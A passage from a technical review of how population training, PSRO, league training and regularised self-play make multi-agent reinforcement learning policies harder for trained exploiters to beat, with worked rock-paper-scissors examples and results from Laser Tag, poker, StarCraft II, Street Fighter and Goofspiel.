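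On either reading, the protection took a lot of compute. Training a victim with 80 opponents takes about 2 billion steps, but it made the exploiter's task only two or three times as long. The compute needed for an attack fell from about 60% to between 1.5% and 2.5% of the total used to train the victim and its opponents.

Exploiters that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, the exploiters' average score began to fall after 20 million steps. By the end of the exploiters' training, self-play therefore looked more robust than population training.

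Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an exploiter against self-play victims may be less stable. If so, the exploiter's later decline doesn't protect those victims much, because an attacker can save copies during training and use the best one. Averages also combine victims that no exploiter beat with victims that lost early. The population-trained victims varied less in robustness, which may matter to a developer who can afford only one training run.

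Given that variation, a developer could instead train several self-play policies, attack each one and keep the hardest to beat. The whole self-play experiment, with five victims and fifteen exploiters, took 875 million steps, less than half as many as training one victim with 80 opponents. The developer would need to test the chosen policy against new exploiters, since it might have done well against the first ones by luck. Czempin and Gleave did not test this approach.

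### Simple Push: two opponents were enough

The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the target. The defender knows which one and tries to get close to it. The aggressor doesn't know, and scores by getting close to the target while keeping the defender away. It therefore has to infer the target from the defender's movements, and a hostile defender can try to mislead it.

Exploiters failed to beat self-play victims in this game until Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which each player could send one of 50 signals. The signals have no effect on the game, and an ideal player would ignore them. With the channel added, an exploiter playing as defender earned almost twice the return that the self-play defender had earned against the same victim. Across different channel sizes, attacks worked with 50 or more signals and failed with fewer than 25. This supports the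 earlier suggestion from the robot experiments that victims are easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what they observe.

The researchers concentrated on protecting the aggressor, because exploiters had much less success when they played as aggressor themselves. They trained victims against 2, 4, 8 and 16 opponents. Against an exploiter trained for 25 million steps, these victims did about as well as the self-play aggressor had done against its ordinary training partner. An exploiter trained for 50 million steps beat them, but not by much.

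Two opponents worked as well as 16, so the defence required three times as much training instead of 17 times as much. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push offers only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows many variations. They also warn that a little variety among opponents may be enough to teach a player to ignore a meaningless channel, so the result may not apply to weaknesses in the game itself.

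They argue that developers will often be able to provide the extra compute. A developer may be able to limit how many games outsiders can play against a policy, and many attackers have small budgets. Once a policy has converged under self-play, more self-play improves it little, so the developer can use the compute to train a population instead.

### Whether different seeds produce different opponents

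Vinitsky et al. and Czempin and Gleave both relied on chance to make the opponents differ, mainly the random seed that sets each network's starting weights. This may produce very little variety. If the learner in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, 80 opponents that each find a best response will all play paper, and training cycles just as it does with one exploiter. Different seeds help when a policy has several weaknesses and an opponent's starting weights determine which one it finds. If one weakness is much easier to find than the rest, most of the opponents may learn to exploit it.

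Vinitsky and colleagues similarly expected adversaries to become identical if the robot has only one way to fail, and to diverge as the number of ways increases. They found random variation sufficient for their robots. The Laser Tag results also suggest that extra seeds helped, though this may be because a larger population contained stronger opponents rather than more varied ones.

Other researchers directly reward opponents for being different. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains some of its opponents in sequence, with a bonus for choosing actions unlike the average of earlier opponents' actions. This ensures that the opponents behave differently, but they might still exploit the same weakness, as the many variants of the cyclic attack did in Go.

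*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* defines difference by results. For a population of $m$ policies, its objective is to maximise

$$\sum_{i}\left(U_i(\pi_i,\pi_i)-\frac{\lambda}{m-1}\sum_{j\ne i}U_i(\pi_i,\pi_j)\right),$$

where $U_i(\pi_i,\pi_j)$ is the score of policy $i$ when it plays with policy $j$, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. Each policy should do well with a copy of itself and badly with the other members, so the population fills up with incompatible conventions.

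The paper uses this objective only for cooperative games. It would have no effect in a symmetric zero-sum game, because a policy scores 0 on average against its copy and the two scores in every other pairing cancel. Developers working on such games need a different measure, such as whether two exploiters beat different victims. Czempin and Gleave leave open whether a smaller population trained for maximum variety could protect as well as a large one.

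### The dispute over larger populations

Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to 11 adversaries for the hopper, the most that would fit in memory. Performance on the friction tests improved with up to three adversaries and then generally declined. They suspected that each adversary got too little practice, because the total number of training steps stayed the same.

Kuutti and colleagues also fixed the total number of training episodes, and they found a peak at 25 adversaries. Each adversary had an average of 100 episodes when there were 25 of them, but only 50 episodes when there were 50. The team offers the same explanation and suggests that more adversaries might still help if total training grew too.

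Czempin and Gleave removed this limit by training every opponent for as long as the protagonist. They also argue that an adversary that can only push a robot has fewer distinct strategies than an opponent in a two-player game, so a small group may cover most of them. In Laser Tag, resistance to attack generally kept increasing up to 80 opponents, which suggests that undertrained adversaries explain part of the early peaks. But in Simple Push, using more than two opponents brought no further gain, even though each was fully trained. The useful number of opponents seems to depend on the game, and Czempin and Gleave suspect that it depends more on the number of broad strategies than on the number of possible states.

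The disagreement is partly about whether to hold the total training budget constant. If the budget is fixed, it has to be divided among the opponents, and beyond some number, adding more makes the results worse. If the budget grows with each added opponent, results may keep improving, but in Laser Tag the gains were small relative to the extra training.

### Recent tests

Several later studies compare population-trained agents with other agents, but use test opponents that were not trained to beat them. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, repeat the claim that larger populations bring diminishing returns. In one particle game, they added two adversaries to the training of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which improved its performance as the adversary against their own method by 90%. Their method, a form of fictitious play with policies that can represent several distinct behaviours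 at once, performed about as well without extra adversaries. These matches were between agents that had finished training, so they don't show which agent would be harder for a new exploiter to beat.

*MAGE* (2026) trained language-model agents to play tic-tac-toe against either one fixed opponent or a varied group. The agent trained against one opponent did slightly better against a weaker search program, while the agent trained against the group did better against a stronger one. The success rate also depended on the mix of opponents. It was 67.2% when half were search programs and half were random or fixed-pattern players, and 57.8% when fixed-pattern players dominated. The paper concludes that varied opponents produce more robust policies, but a stronger version of a search program is a much easier test than an opponent trained to exploit the agent's particular mistakes.

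*Reinforcement Learning* reports fighting-game results from new exploiters, but these results repeat the figures of an earlier benchmark, *FightLadder* (2024), so they are not a second test. In Street Fighter, the exploiters won between 88% and 97% of games against agents that had trained with large, growing populations. Those populations were more elaborate than groups of opponents with different seeds, because the training methods also chose which opponents the learner faced most often.

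## Populations weighted by a game solver, and league training

Opponents that differ only in their random seeds may all exploit the same weakness, so that most games against them teach the learner little. A trainer can instead use results between the policies found so far to work out how often the learner should play each one. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) do this with a game solver. League training, which DeepMind used to build the StarCraft II program AlphaStar, chooses opponents by simpler rules and adds separate agents that search for weaknesses.

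### Policy-space response oracles step by step

Lanctot and colleagues start with one random policy for each player. The trainer then repeats four steps.

1. It simulates games between all pairs of policies and records the average scores in a table.
2. It solves the table as a small game in which a player's only decision is which policy to use. The solution gives each policy a probability.
3. It trains a new policy against this mixture, drawing one frozen opponent from it for each game.
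4. It adds the new policy to the population and returns to step 1, until new policies no longer beat the mixture or the budget runs out.

The finished agent is a policy ensemble that draws one policy from the final mixture before each game. The solver in step 2 usually computes a Nash equilibrium of the table. If it instead weights all policies equally, the method becomes a form of fictitious play.

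With exact best responses and Nash weights, PSRO is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, as the double oracle method is, because each round either adds a new policy or shows that no policy beats the mixture. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a slightly weaker condition, which is that training must have some chance of finding a profitable deviation whenever one exists. Even then, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

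A neural network's failure to beat the mixture proves much less, as with any failed attack. Bighashdel and colleagues cite the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for this result, meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (Nash equilibrium).

### A trick that training never finds

A larger version of rock-paper-scissors shows how much harm a missed response can do. It adds a trick, T, that beats rock, paper and scissors by 0.5 each, and a naive action, D, that beats T by 1 but loses to the other three by 1 each. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

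| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | T | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| **T** | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| **D** | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose T stands for a long plan that gives a reward only when a player completes it, so training never discovers it. PSRO finds rock, paper and scissors, mixes them equally, and stops because no policy it can train beats that mixture on average. The estimated exploitability is 0, but an opponent who plays T wins an average of 0.5 per round.

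To find the true equilibrium, let $a$ be the total probability of rock, paper and scissors, split equally, and let $t$ and $d$ be the probabilities of T and D. An opponent wins $d-0.5t$ on average with any of the first three actions, $0.5a-d$ with T and $t-a$ with D. None of these can be positive at equilibrium, which forces

$$d \le 0.5t \le 0.5a \le d.$$

All four quantities must therefore be equal, so $a=0.4$, $t=0.4$ and $d=0.2$. The naive action gets a fifth of the weight because it is the only one that beats T.

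The next table shows how PSRO progresses in this game when it uses exact best responses. The last column gives the population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability of any mixture of the policies found so far.

| Policies found | Solver's mixture | Exploitability of that mixture | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | 0.5 |
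| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same and T | Always T | 1 | 0.2 |
| All five | 0.4 to the first three together, 0.4 to T, 0.2 to D | 0 | 0 |

At first, finding T makes the agent easier to exploit. T beats everything else in the population, so the solver plays it all the time, and an opponent can win every round with D. If the budget runs out here, the agent is worse off than if it had never found T. Playing T only 60% of the time would have limited its losses to 0.2, but the solver does not choose that mixture while D is missing from its table.

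A variant called anytime PSRO looks for the least exploitable mixture directly. It trains an outside opponent against the population while adjusting the weights to reduce that opponent's winnings. This helps only if the outside opponent learns D, because otherwise always playing T would still appear safe.

### Early tests in Laser Tag and poker

Lanctot and colleagues worried that a new policy would learn to beat one exact equilibrium and little else, so one of their solvers gives every policy a minimum share of the games. In their poker experiments, exploitability was lowest when they spread 40% of the weight evenly over the whole population.

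"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" begins by measuring how far policies depend on their training partners. In Laser Tag, the researchers trained several pairs of agents with different random seeds, then swapped the partners. Pairs that had not trained together collected 34% less reward on one map and 72% less on another. With ten levels of a parallel version of PSRO, these losses fell to 5.5% and 15%. Players lost no points when tagged in this version of the game, so the figures show how well agents performed with unfamiliar partners but not how much an opponent trained to exploit them could gain.

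The paper recommends playing the final mixture instead of the newest policy. When paired with policies it had not trained with, the newest policy lost more reward than the mixture on two of the maps (14.7% versus 5.5%, and 27% versus 8.2%) but less on the third (11.8% versus 15%).

In Leduc poker, which is small enough for exploitability to be measured exactly, PSRO's exploitability fell faster than that of a neural-network form of fictitious play, but later levelled off at a higher value. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO mixes policies too coarsely, because the agent draws a whole policy before the game and can't adjust the mixture at each decision.

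An agent that draws from a set of deterministic policies may need many of them to stay unpredictable. In five rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who sees every previous move, it needs at least $3^5 = 243$, because every sequence of five moves must be possible. An agent that randomises each round needs only one policy. A later variant, extensive-form double oracle, reduces this problem by solving for a mixture at each decision.

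PSRO scored better than fictitious play against several fixed poker opponents, including weak ones. Its lower worst-case performance may therefore result partly from responding more strongly to opponents' mistakes.

### One network for the whole population

A trainer often can't tell whether a policy has finished learning or has only stopped improving temporarily. If training stops on a fixed schedule, half-trained policies enter the population, and each new policy has to relearn the basic skills of the game. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) uses a single network for every policy. The network receives the mixture of opponents as an extra input and learns a separate response to each mixture. All the policies keep training together, and the rest can use what one learns about movement or memory.

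The main test was running-with-scissors, in which two players walk around a grid collecting rock, paper and scissors before comparing what they hold. Each player sees only a small area, so it must infer the opponent's choice, for instance from which items are missing. Liu and colleagues trained four populations, each with a different maximum size. Larger populations were less exploitable, but going beyond eight policies helped little. The number of distinct policies levelled off at 12 even when the network had room for more.

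This plateau could mean that 12 policies cover most of the game, or that training could no longer find the remaining responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that exploiters became harder to find. Their measure of exploitability can't distinguish between these explanations, because it scores the best mixture from each population against the other. In the five-action game, two populations that both lack T would tie, even though a policy from outside them could beat either one.

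In another experiment, the researchers trained new agents against frozen mixtures of NeuPL's policies. Agents that started from random weights learned to beat a mixture of the first two policies but, despite prolonged training, failed against mixtures of the first four or seven. Agents that started with the network's trained components for processing observations and storing memories did find exploits. The failure of attackers trained from scratch therefore doesn't show that a policy is robust, since an attacker that starts with trained components may still exploit it.

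NeuPL also beat populations of eight policies from ordinary PSRO, including populations trained for twice as many steps. Shared skills are a likely reason, since giving each ordinary PSRO policy more training made little difference.

### Whether to reward opponents for being different

Many variants of PSRO train a new policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2\sim\sigma}\left[V^{\pi,\pi_2}\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Div}(\pi),$$

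where $\sigma$ is the solver's mixture, $\mathrm{Div}(\pi)$ measures how much the policy differs from the existing population, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Some measures compare what the policies do, and others compare their results. Policy-space diversity, or PSD-PSRO, rewards a policy for behaving unlike any mixture of those already present. The aim is to widen the choice of mixtures, because a wider choice can lower population exploitability but never raise it.

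Huang, Lian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conflux-PSRO* that such bonuses pull training away from winning. The population may then fill with unusual but weak policies, and exploitability stays high until the search has covered nearly everything.

The five-action game gives some support to both sides. Once PSRO has found rock, paper and scissors, T earns 0.5 against the mixture and D loses 1. If D's diversity bonus exceeds T's by more than 1.5, training adds D first. The solver gives D no weight, because it loses to everything else in the table, but adding it still helps. An agent that played D a fifth of the time would lose only 0.2 to an opponent using T, down from 0.5. When training finds T in the next round, the solver goes straight to the full equilibrium without first playing T all the time. The bonus works here because the full equilibrium uses D. In a game with hundreds of weak actions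 that no equilibrium uses, the same bonus could consume most of the training budget.

Conflux-PSRO combines existing policies to get stronger responses. It picks a few policies that have high weight in the solver's mixture and differ from one another, then trains a router to choose among them at each decision. It then trains a single new network to imitate the combination and adds that network to the population. In Leduc poker and Goofspiel, this gave lower exploitability than several earlier variants, including PSD-PSRO. In Goofspiel, where the best possible score is 1, the new responses scored about 0.2 higher on average.

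But Huang and colleagues kept a diversity bonus in their method, and removing it made the results considerably worse. Their experiments therefore support keeping the bonus and combining it with a stronger way of finding responses. Extra training may also account for some of the improvement, because each routing round trains an opponent, the router and the new network, while an ordinary round trains only one policy.

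Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, ran PSRO with and without the PSD bonus in 13-card Goofspiel, using equal budgets and four ways to weight the population. The table gives the estimated population exploitability early and late in training.

| Weights | 19.2 million steps, no bonus | 19.2 million steps, bonus | 153.6 million steps, no bonus | 153.6 million steps, bonus |
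|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Equilibrium-like, with a minimum share for each policy | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| AlphaRank, an evolutionary ranking | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

The bonus made results worse early in training under all four rules, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' objection. By the end of training, it had improved results under three. The final differences under Nash weights and AlphaRank are small compared with the variation between runs, so the benefit is clear only under the other two rules. Whether the bonus is worthwhile seems to depend on how long training can continue.

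### Choosing a policy by what it adds to the population

Ordinary PSRO adds whichever policy does best against the current mixture, even if that policy does little to make the population safer. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can be extremely inefficient. For any rule that computes the mixture's weights only from results between policies already in the population, they construct a game of any chosen size in which PSRO either fails to converge or has to add every strategy. With 100 strategies, PSRO needs at least 99 additions to converge. The game's equilibrium can be a single strategy, which a solver with information about the whole game could reach in three additions.

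No solver has that information in a large game. Their method, Global PSRO, approximates it by testing several possible additions in each round.

1. It forms a pool of $K$ opponent mixtures, one from an ordinary solver and the rest at random.
2. It trains a response to each mixture, using one shared network to save computation.
3. For each response, it estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding it. To do so, it trains an outside opponent while adjusting the population's weights.
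4. It adds the response that gives the lowest estimate, together with the outside opponent used to test it.

With exact best responses, the expected number of additions in their constructed games is at most

$$2+\frac{2S}{1-(1-c)^{K-1}},$$

where $S$ is the number of strategies in the equilibrium and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the game. With $S=1$ and a very large pool, the bound approaches 4. With a pool of ten and $c=0.01$, it is about 25, so the advantage depends on random mixtures having a reasonable chance of leading to a useful policy.

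In 13-card Goofspiel, Global PSRO finished with an estimated population exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.132 for the best competing method, a version of NeuPL, and 0.193 for ordinary PSRO with Nash weights. Choosing among the candidates at random removed much of the benefit, which suggests that the selection step matters as well as the shared network. Ordinary PSRO did slightly better in Kuhn poker, where the population soon covers most of the game.

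Population exploitability can understate how exploitable an agent is, because it assumes that the agent plays the safest mixture available. In the five-action game, a population containing every action except D has a population exploitability of 0.2, but the ordinary solver's mixture loses 1. The Goofspiel estimates could also be too low, because they come from trained opponents that may have missed the same tricks as the population.

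### Policies written as code

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked a language model to write each new policy as a computer program instead of training a neural network. The prompt contains the game's rules and either the code of the policies in the solver's mixture or a description of them. In two of the three versions, the model revises its program after seeing its score. The most powerful version uses AlphaEvolve, a system that creates and selects variants of a program over many generations.

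The researchers tested the method on 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. They ran each version for 20 iterations and measured the final mixture against 43 programs that people had written for past competitions.

| Method | Average score per match | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Code, with simple revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Code, without revisions or information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
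| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |

Moving at random is an equilibrium that can be written in one line of code, and its expected score is 0 against every opponent. Neural PSRO finished far from that equilibrium, losing an average of 0.42 a round to the opponent that beat it by the most. Its networks remember earlier moves, which lets them respond to patterns but can also make them predictable. The third row shows that the language model couldn't produce a robust program from its existing knowledge alone and needed information about the opponents in the population.

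The losses in this table are lower bounds on exploitability, since nobody trained an opponent against the finished mixtures. The poker test used an even narrower group of opponents: an equilibrium player, a player who always calls and one who folds whenever possible. In 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, the AlphaEvolve version lost 4.4 to its toughest opponent, and neural PSRO lost 58.4. The toughest opponent was always the equilibrium player, which does not try to exploit its opponents' particular mistakes.

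A developer can at least read the code of these policies, though so could someone looking for a weakness. One rock-paper-scissors program, for example, runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and gives far more weight to those that have recently been right. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in games such as StarCraft, where a description of the position might not fit in a prompt.

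### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time and see only part of the map. Each player controls one of three races, which have different units. The game has too many strategies for a developer to list, and each training run takes a great deal of computation. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained AlphaStar with a league, which works like PSRO but doesn't solve for an equilibrium before each new policy.

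KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three kinds of learner in AlphaStar's league. All the learners started from networks that imitated human games. The league periodically gained a frozen copy of each learner and eventually held close to a thousand policies.

| Learner | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all frozen copies in the league | To become strong against everyone |
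| Main exploiter | The main agents | To find weaknesses in the current main agents |
| League exploiter | All frozen copies in the league | To find weaknesses that the whole league shares |

Both kinds of exploiter could return to the human-trained starting network after adding a copy to the league. This lets an exploiter look for a new attack instead of refining its last one. The attackers in the nine-round Go experiment had no such reset and kept varying the same ring capture. Starting from human play also lets an exploiter use long plans, such as the trick T, that random exploration might never complete.

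When main agents played past members of the league, they more often faced those they seldom beat, as in prioritised self-play. The exploiters kept adding new opponents of this kind.

Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on one map with one pairing of races to see which parts of the design mattered. Adding exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league harder for other leagues to beat. Pure self-play also produced strong agents, but they did worse against some of their own past versions than agents that combined self-play with weighted sampling. These comparisons support the design, but they test exploitability only against opponents that some league had already produced.

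The exploiters seem to have taught AlphaStar specific defences. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We Spoke to Google About Their AI That Can Play at StarCraft 2 Grandmaster Level*, the professional player Dario Wünsch showed a match in which AlphaStar used a single unit to close a gap in a wall of buildings. Vinyals credited this to reinforcement learning, and especially to the exploiters, because an exploiter would take advantage of an imperfect wall.

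AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. This ranking reflects its average performance against people who mostly had no chance to study it. In replays that DeepMind released, Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon openings such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive cannons beside the opponent's base early in the game. Although this is a well-known human tactic, training in a league of nearly a thousand policies that started from human play had not made AlphaStar secure against it.

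### Street Fighter

*FightLadder* compared league training and PSRO in Street Fighter II, with separate learners for the fighters on the left and right of the screen. For each side, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, while PSRO trained one learner at a time.

Both methods lowered exploitability compared with training on the single-player game. But new exploiters still won at least 88% of games, so neither method can have cut the exploiters' win rate by more than 12 percentage points.

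People could exploit the agents without training anything, and a player won rather consistently by staying defensive and answering with well-timed low kicks. The populations may never have contained an opponent that fought this way, or the agents may have met one too rarely to learn a reply. A longer run might fix either problem, but the weakness remained even though the main exploiters trained only against the current main agents.

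## Regularised self-play as an alternative to populations

PSRO and league training counter cycling with a population of policies, which takes a lot of computation to train. Some researchers argue that a population is unnecessary. They say self-play fails because its learning dynamics cycle around the equilibrium, and that regularisation, a penalty for moving away from a chosen reference policy, can stop the cycling.

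### Circling with small steps

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to a full best response jumps from one action to the next. A neural network changes more gradually, but it can still circle. Let $u_a$ be the average payoff of action $a$ against a copy of the learner, so that $u_R = p_S - p_P$, $u_P = p_R - p_S$ and $u_S = p_P - p_R$. A common gradual rule changes each probability to

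$$p_a' = \frac{p_a\,e^{\eta u_a}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b p_b\,e^{\eta u_b},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $Z$ makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the learner starts with the rock-heavy policy and $\eta$ is 0.1. Against this policy, paper wins an average of 0.25 a round and scissors loses 0.25, so one step raises paper from 0.25 to 0.256 and lowers scissors to 0.244. Rock hardly changes. As paper becomes more common, scissors starts to win on average, and later rock does.

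The product $p_R p_P p_S$ shows whether the learner gets closer to equilibrium. It is 1/27 at the equilibrium and 0 for a policy that never plays one of the actions. The three payoffs sum to 0, so their exponential factors cancel and each step divides the product by $Z^3$. Because $e^x$ is at least $1+x$ and a policy's average payoff against a copy of itself is 0, $Z$ is above 1 everywhere except at the equilibrium. Every step from any other policy therefore moves the learner further from equilibrium. Smaller steps only slow this down, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the policy follows a closed loop.

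Near the equilibrium, with $\eta = 0.1$, the policy takes about 109 steps to circle the equilibrium and ends each lap about 20% further from it. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) reports that plain gradient self-play in rock-paper-scissors had a NashConv of 1.999, out of a possible 2, after 5,000 steps.

### A penalty and a moving reference

With regularisation, the learner maximises its average payoff minus $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the reference policy, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, and

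$$\mathrm{KL}(p,\rho) = \sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{\rho_a}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. If the steps are small enough, self-play now settles at a policy in which each $p_a$ is proportional to $\rho_a e^{u_a/\alpha}$.

The table starts with the rock-heavy policy as the reference and uses $\alpha = 0.2$. Each time the learner's policy converges, the trainer makes it the new reference and continues training.

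| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reference | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| First settled policy | 0.350 | 0.366 | 0.284 | 0.066 |
| Second settled policy | 0.320 | 0.349 | 0.331 | 0.029 |
| Third settled policy | 0.329 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.005 |

If the trainer never changed the reference, the learner would stay at the first policy it settled on. A weaker penalty would bring that policy closer to equilibrium but would damp the circling less. A reference that plays all three actions with equal probability would give the exact equilibrium, but only because this game's equilibrium is uniform.

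Moving the reference works because each settled policy is consistent with its own payoffs. The gradual rule without a penalty uses the payoffs of the old policy. When the payoffs come from the new policy, the same calculation gives $Z \le 1$, so the product $p_R p_P p_S$ rises with every change of reference.

### Regularised Nash dynamics

DeepMind used this idea to train DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), which repeats three steps.

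1. It changes the reward. If player $i$ chooses action $a_i$ and the opponent, written $-i$, chooses $a_{-i}$, player $i$ receives

$$r_i - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)} + \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}.$$

2. It trains by self-play in the changed game until the policies settle.
3. It makes the settled policies the new references and returns to step 1.

Whatever one player loses through the penalty, the other gains, so the changed game is still zero-sum.

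In the theory, step 2 follows the replicator dynamics, which raise the probability of an action in proportion to how far it beats the policy's average:

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{d\tau} = \pi(a)\Big[Q(a) - \sum_b \pi(b)\,Q(b)\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is time and $Q(a)$ is the average changed reward for action $a$. Without the penalty, these dynamics trace closed loops in rock-paper-scissors. With the penalty, the policies settle. Let $H$ be the KL divergence between a player's settled policy and current policy, summed over both players. Perolat and colleagues show that $dH/d\tau \le -\alpha H$, so $H$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha\tau}$. They also cite an earlier proof that the sequence of settled policies converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A larger $\alpha$ makes each stage settle faster but leaves its result closer to the old reference, so the method may need more stages.

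The proof assumes continuous time and that each stage converges fully. DeepNash, however, is a neural network that learns from sampled games and changes its reference policy after a fixed number of updates, between 10,000 and 100,000. Perolat and colleagues say that it converges to an approximate equilibrium in Stratego, but they could not measure its exploitability. They say that estimating a best response during training is computationally intractable in a game of that size.

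### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent adds a second penalty, which limits how far the policy moves in one step. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced it. If $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ against the current opponent, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q(a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big\}.$$

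For a policy with a separate probability for each action, the solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the rule that spiralled outwards. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference and step size $\eta = 0.1$, any $\alpha$ above about 0.017 turns the spiral inwards near the equilibrium. For small $\alpha$, the step size must stay below about $6\alpha$, so a developer who weakens the penalty during training must eventually reduce the step size too.

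Sokota and colleagues prove that magnetic mirror descent reaches a quantal response equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor with each step. A quantal response equilibrium is an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, so it is generally still exploitable in the original game. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent when the trainer moves the reference or gradually reduces the penalty.

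The theory is also weaker for ordinary policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a network towards actions that earned more reward. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gives the first proof that such a method can approach a regularised equilibrium in sequential games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means the guarantee covers the best policy found during the run, which may not be the last one.

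### Seven algorithms in five games

If the penalty and the limit on step size do most of the work, standard policy-gradient methods should succeed too, because they have long included similar terms. A penalty for leaving a uniform policy amounts to the usual bonus for randomness. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested this with seven algorithms:

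- PSRO
- neural fictitious self-play, the neural-network form of fictitious play
- ESCHER, which is based on counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that shifts play in each situation towards actions that would have done better in the past
- R-NaD
- magnetic mirror descent with a fixed uniform reference
- two standard policy-gradient methods, PPO and PPG

The games were a version of Liar's Dice and four nine-cell versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. The researchers wrote software that computes exact exploitability in these games in under two minutes, so the results don't depend on how well anyone trained an attacker.

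For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of training settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps, and the experiment took more than 345,000 processor-hours.

The two standard methods and magnetic mirror descent had the lowest exploitability overall, at roughly equal levels. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in most games, though some of its runs found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Direct matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

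Standard methods worked best when the entropy coefficient, the weight on randomness, was between 0.05 and 0.2, but common libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. Earlier comparisons may therefore have tested PPO with almost none of the regularisation it needed, which could explain why standard methods had looked so weak.

Rudolph and colleagues say their results support the hypothesis but don't establish it. Four of the five games are similar, and the team tested only the original PSRO, not its many variants. The team also expected the population and regret-based methods to lose, so it published all its settings and results. The short runs may have hurt PSRO in particular, because it divides its steps among many policies. In the Goofspiel experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary PSRO was still improving well beyond 10 million steps.

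Doing best in this comparison also didn't mean reaching equilibrium. After 10 million steps, Rudolph and colleagues' version of magnetic mirror descent had an exploitability of about 0.14 in one variant of tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one of Hex. A non-neural solver that stores every situation separately reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same games.

### GARIP and a game without cycles

Later experiments disagree about how much the choice of reference matters. Savcı's method, GARIP, uses the running average of the learner's own policies as the reference, so the reference moves a little at every step. In matrix games, each update takes an ordinary gradient-based step to a policy $\pi'$ and then moves part of the way back towards the average $\bar\pi_t$:

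$$\pi_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,\pi' + \beta\,\bar\pi_t.$$

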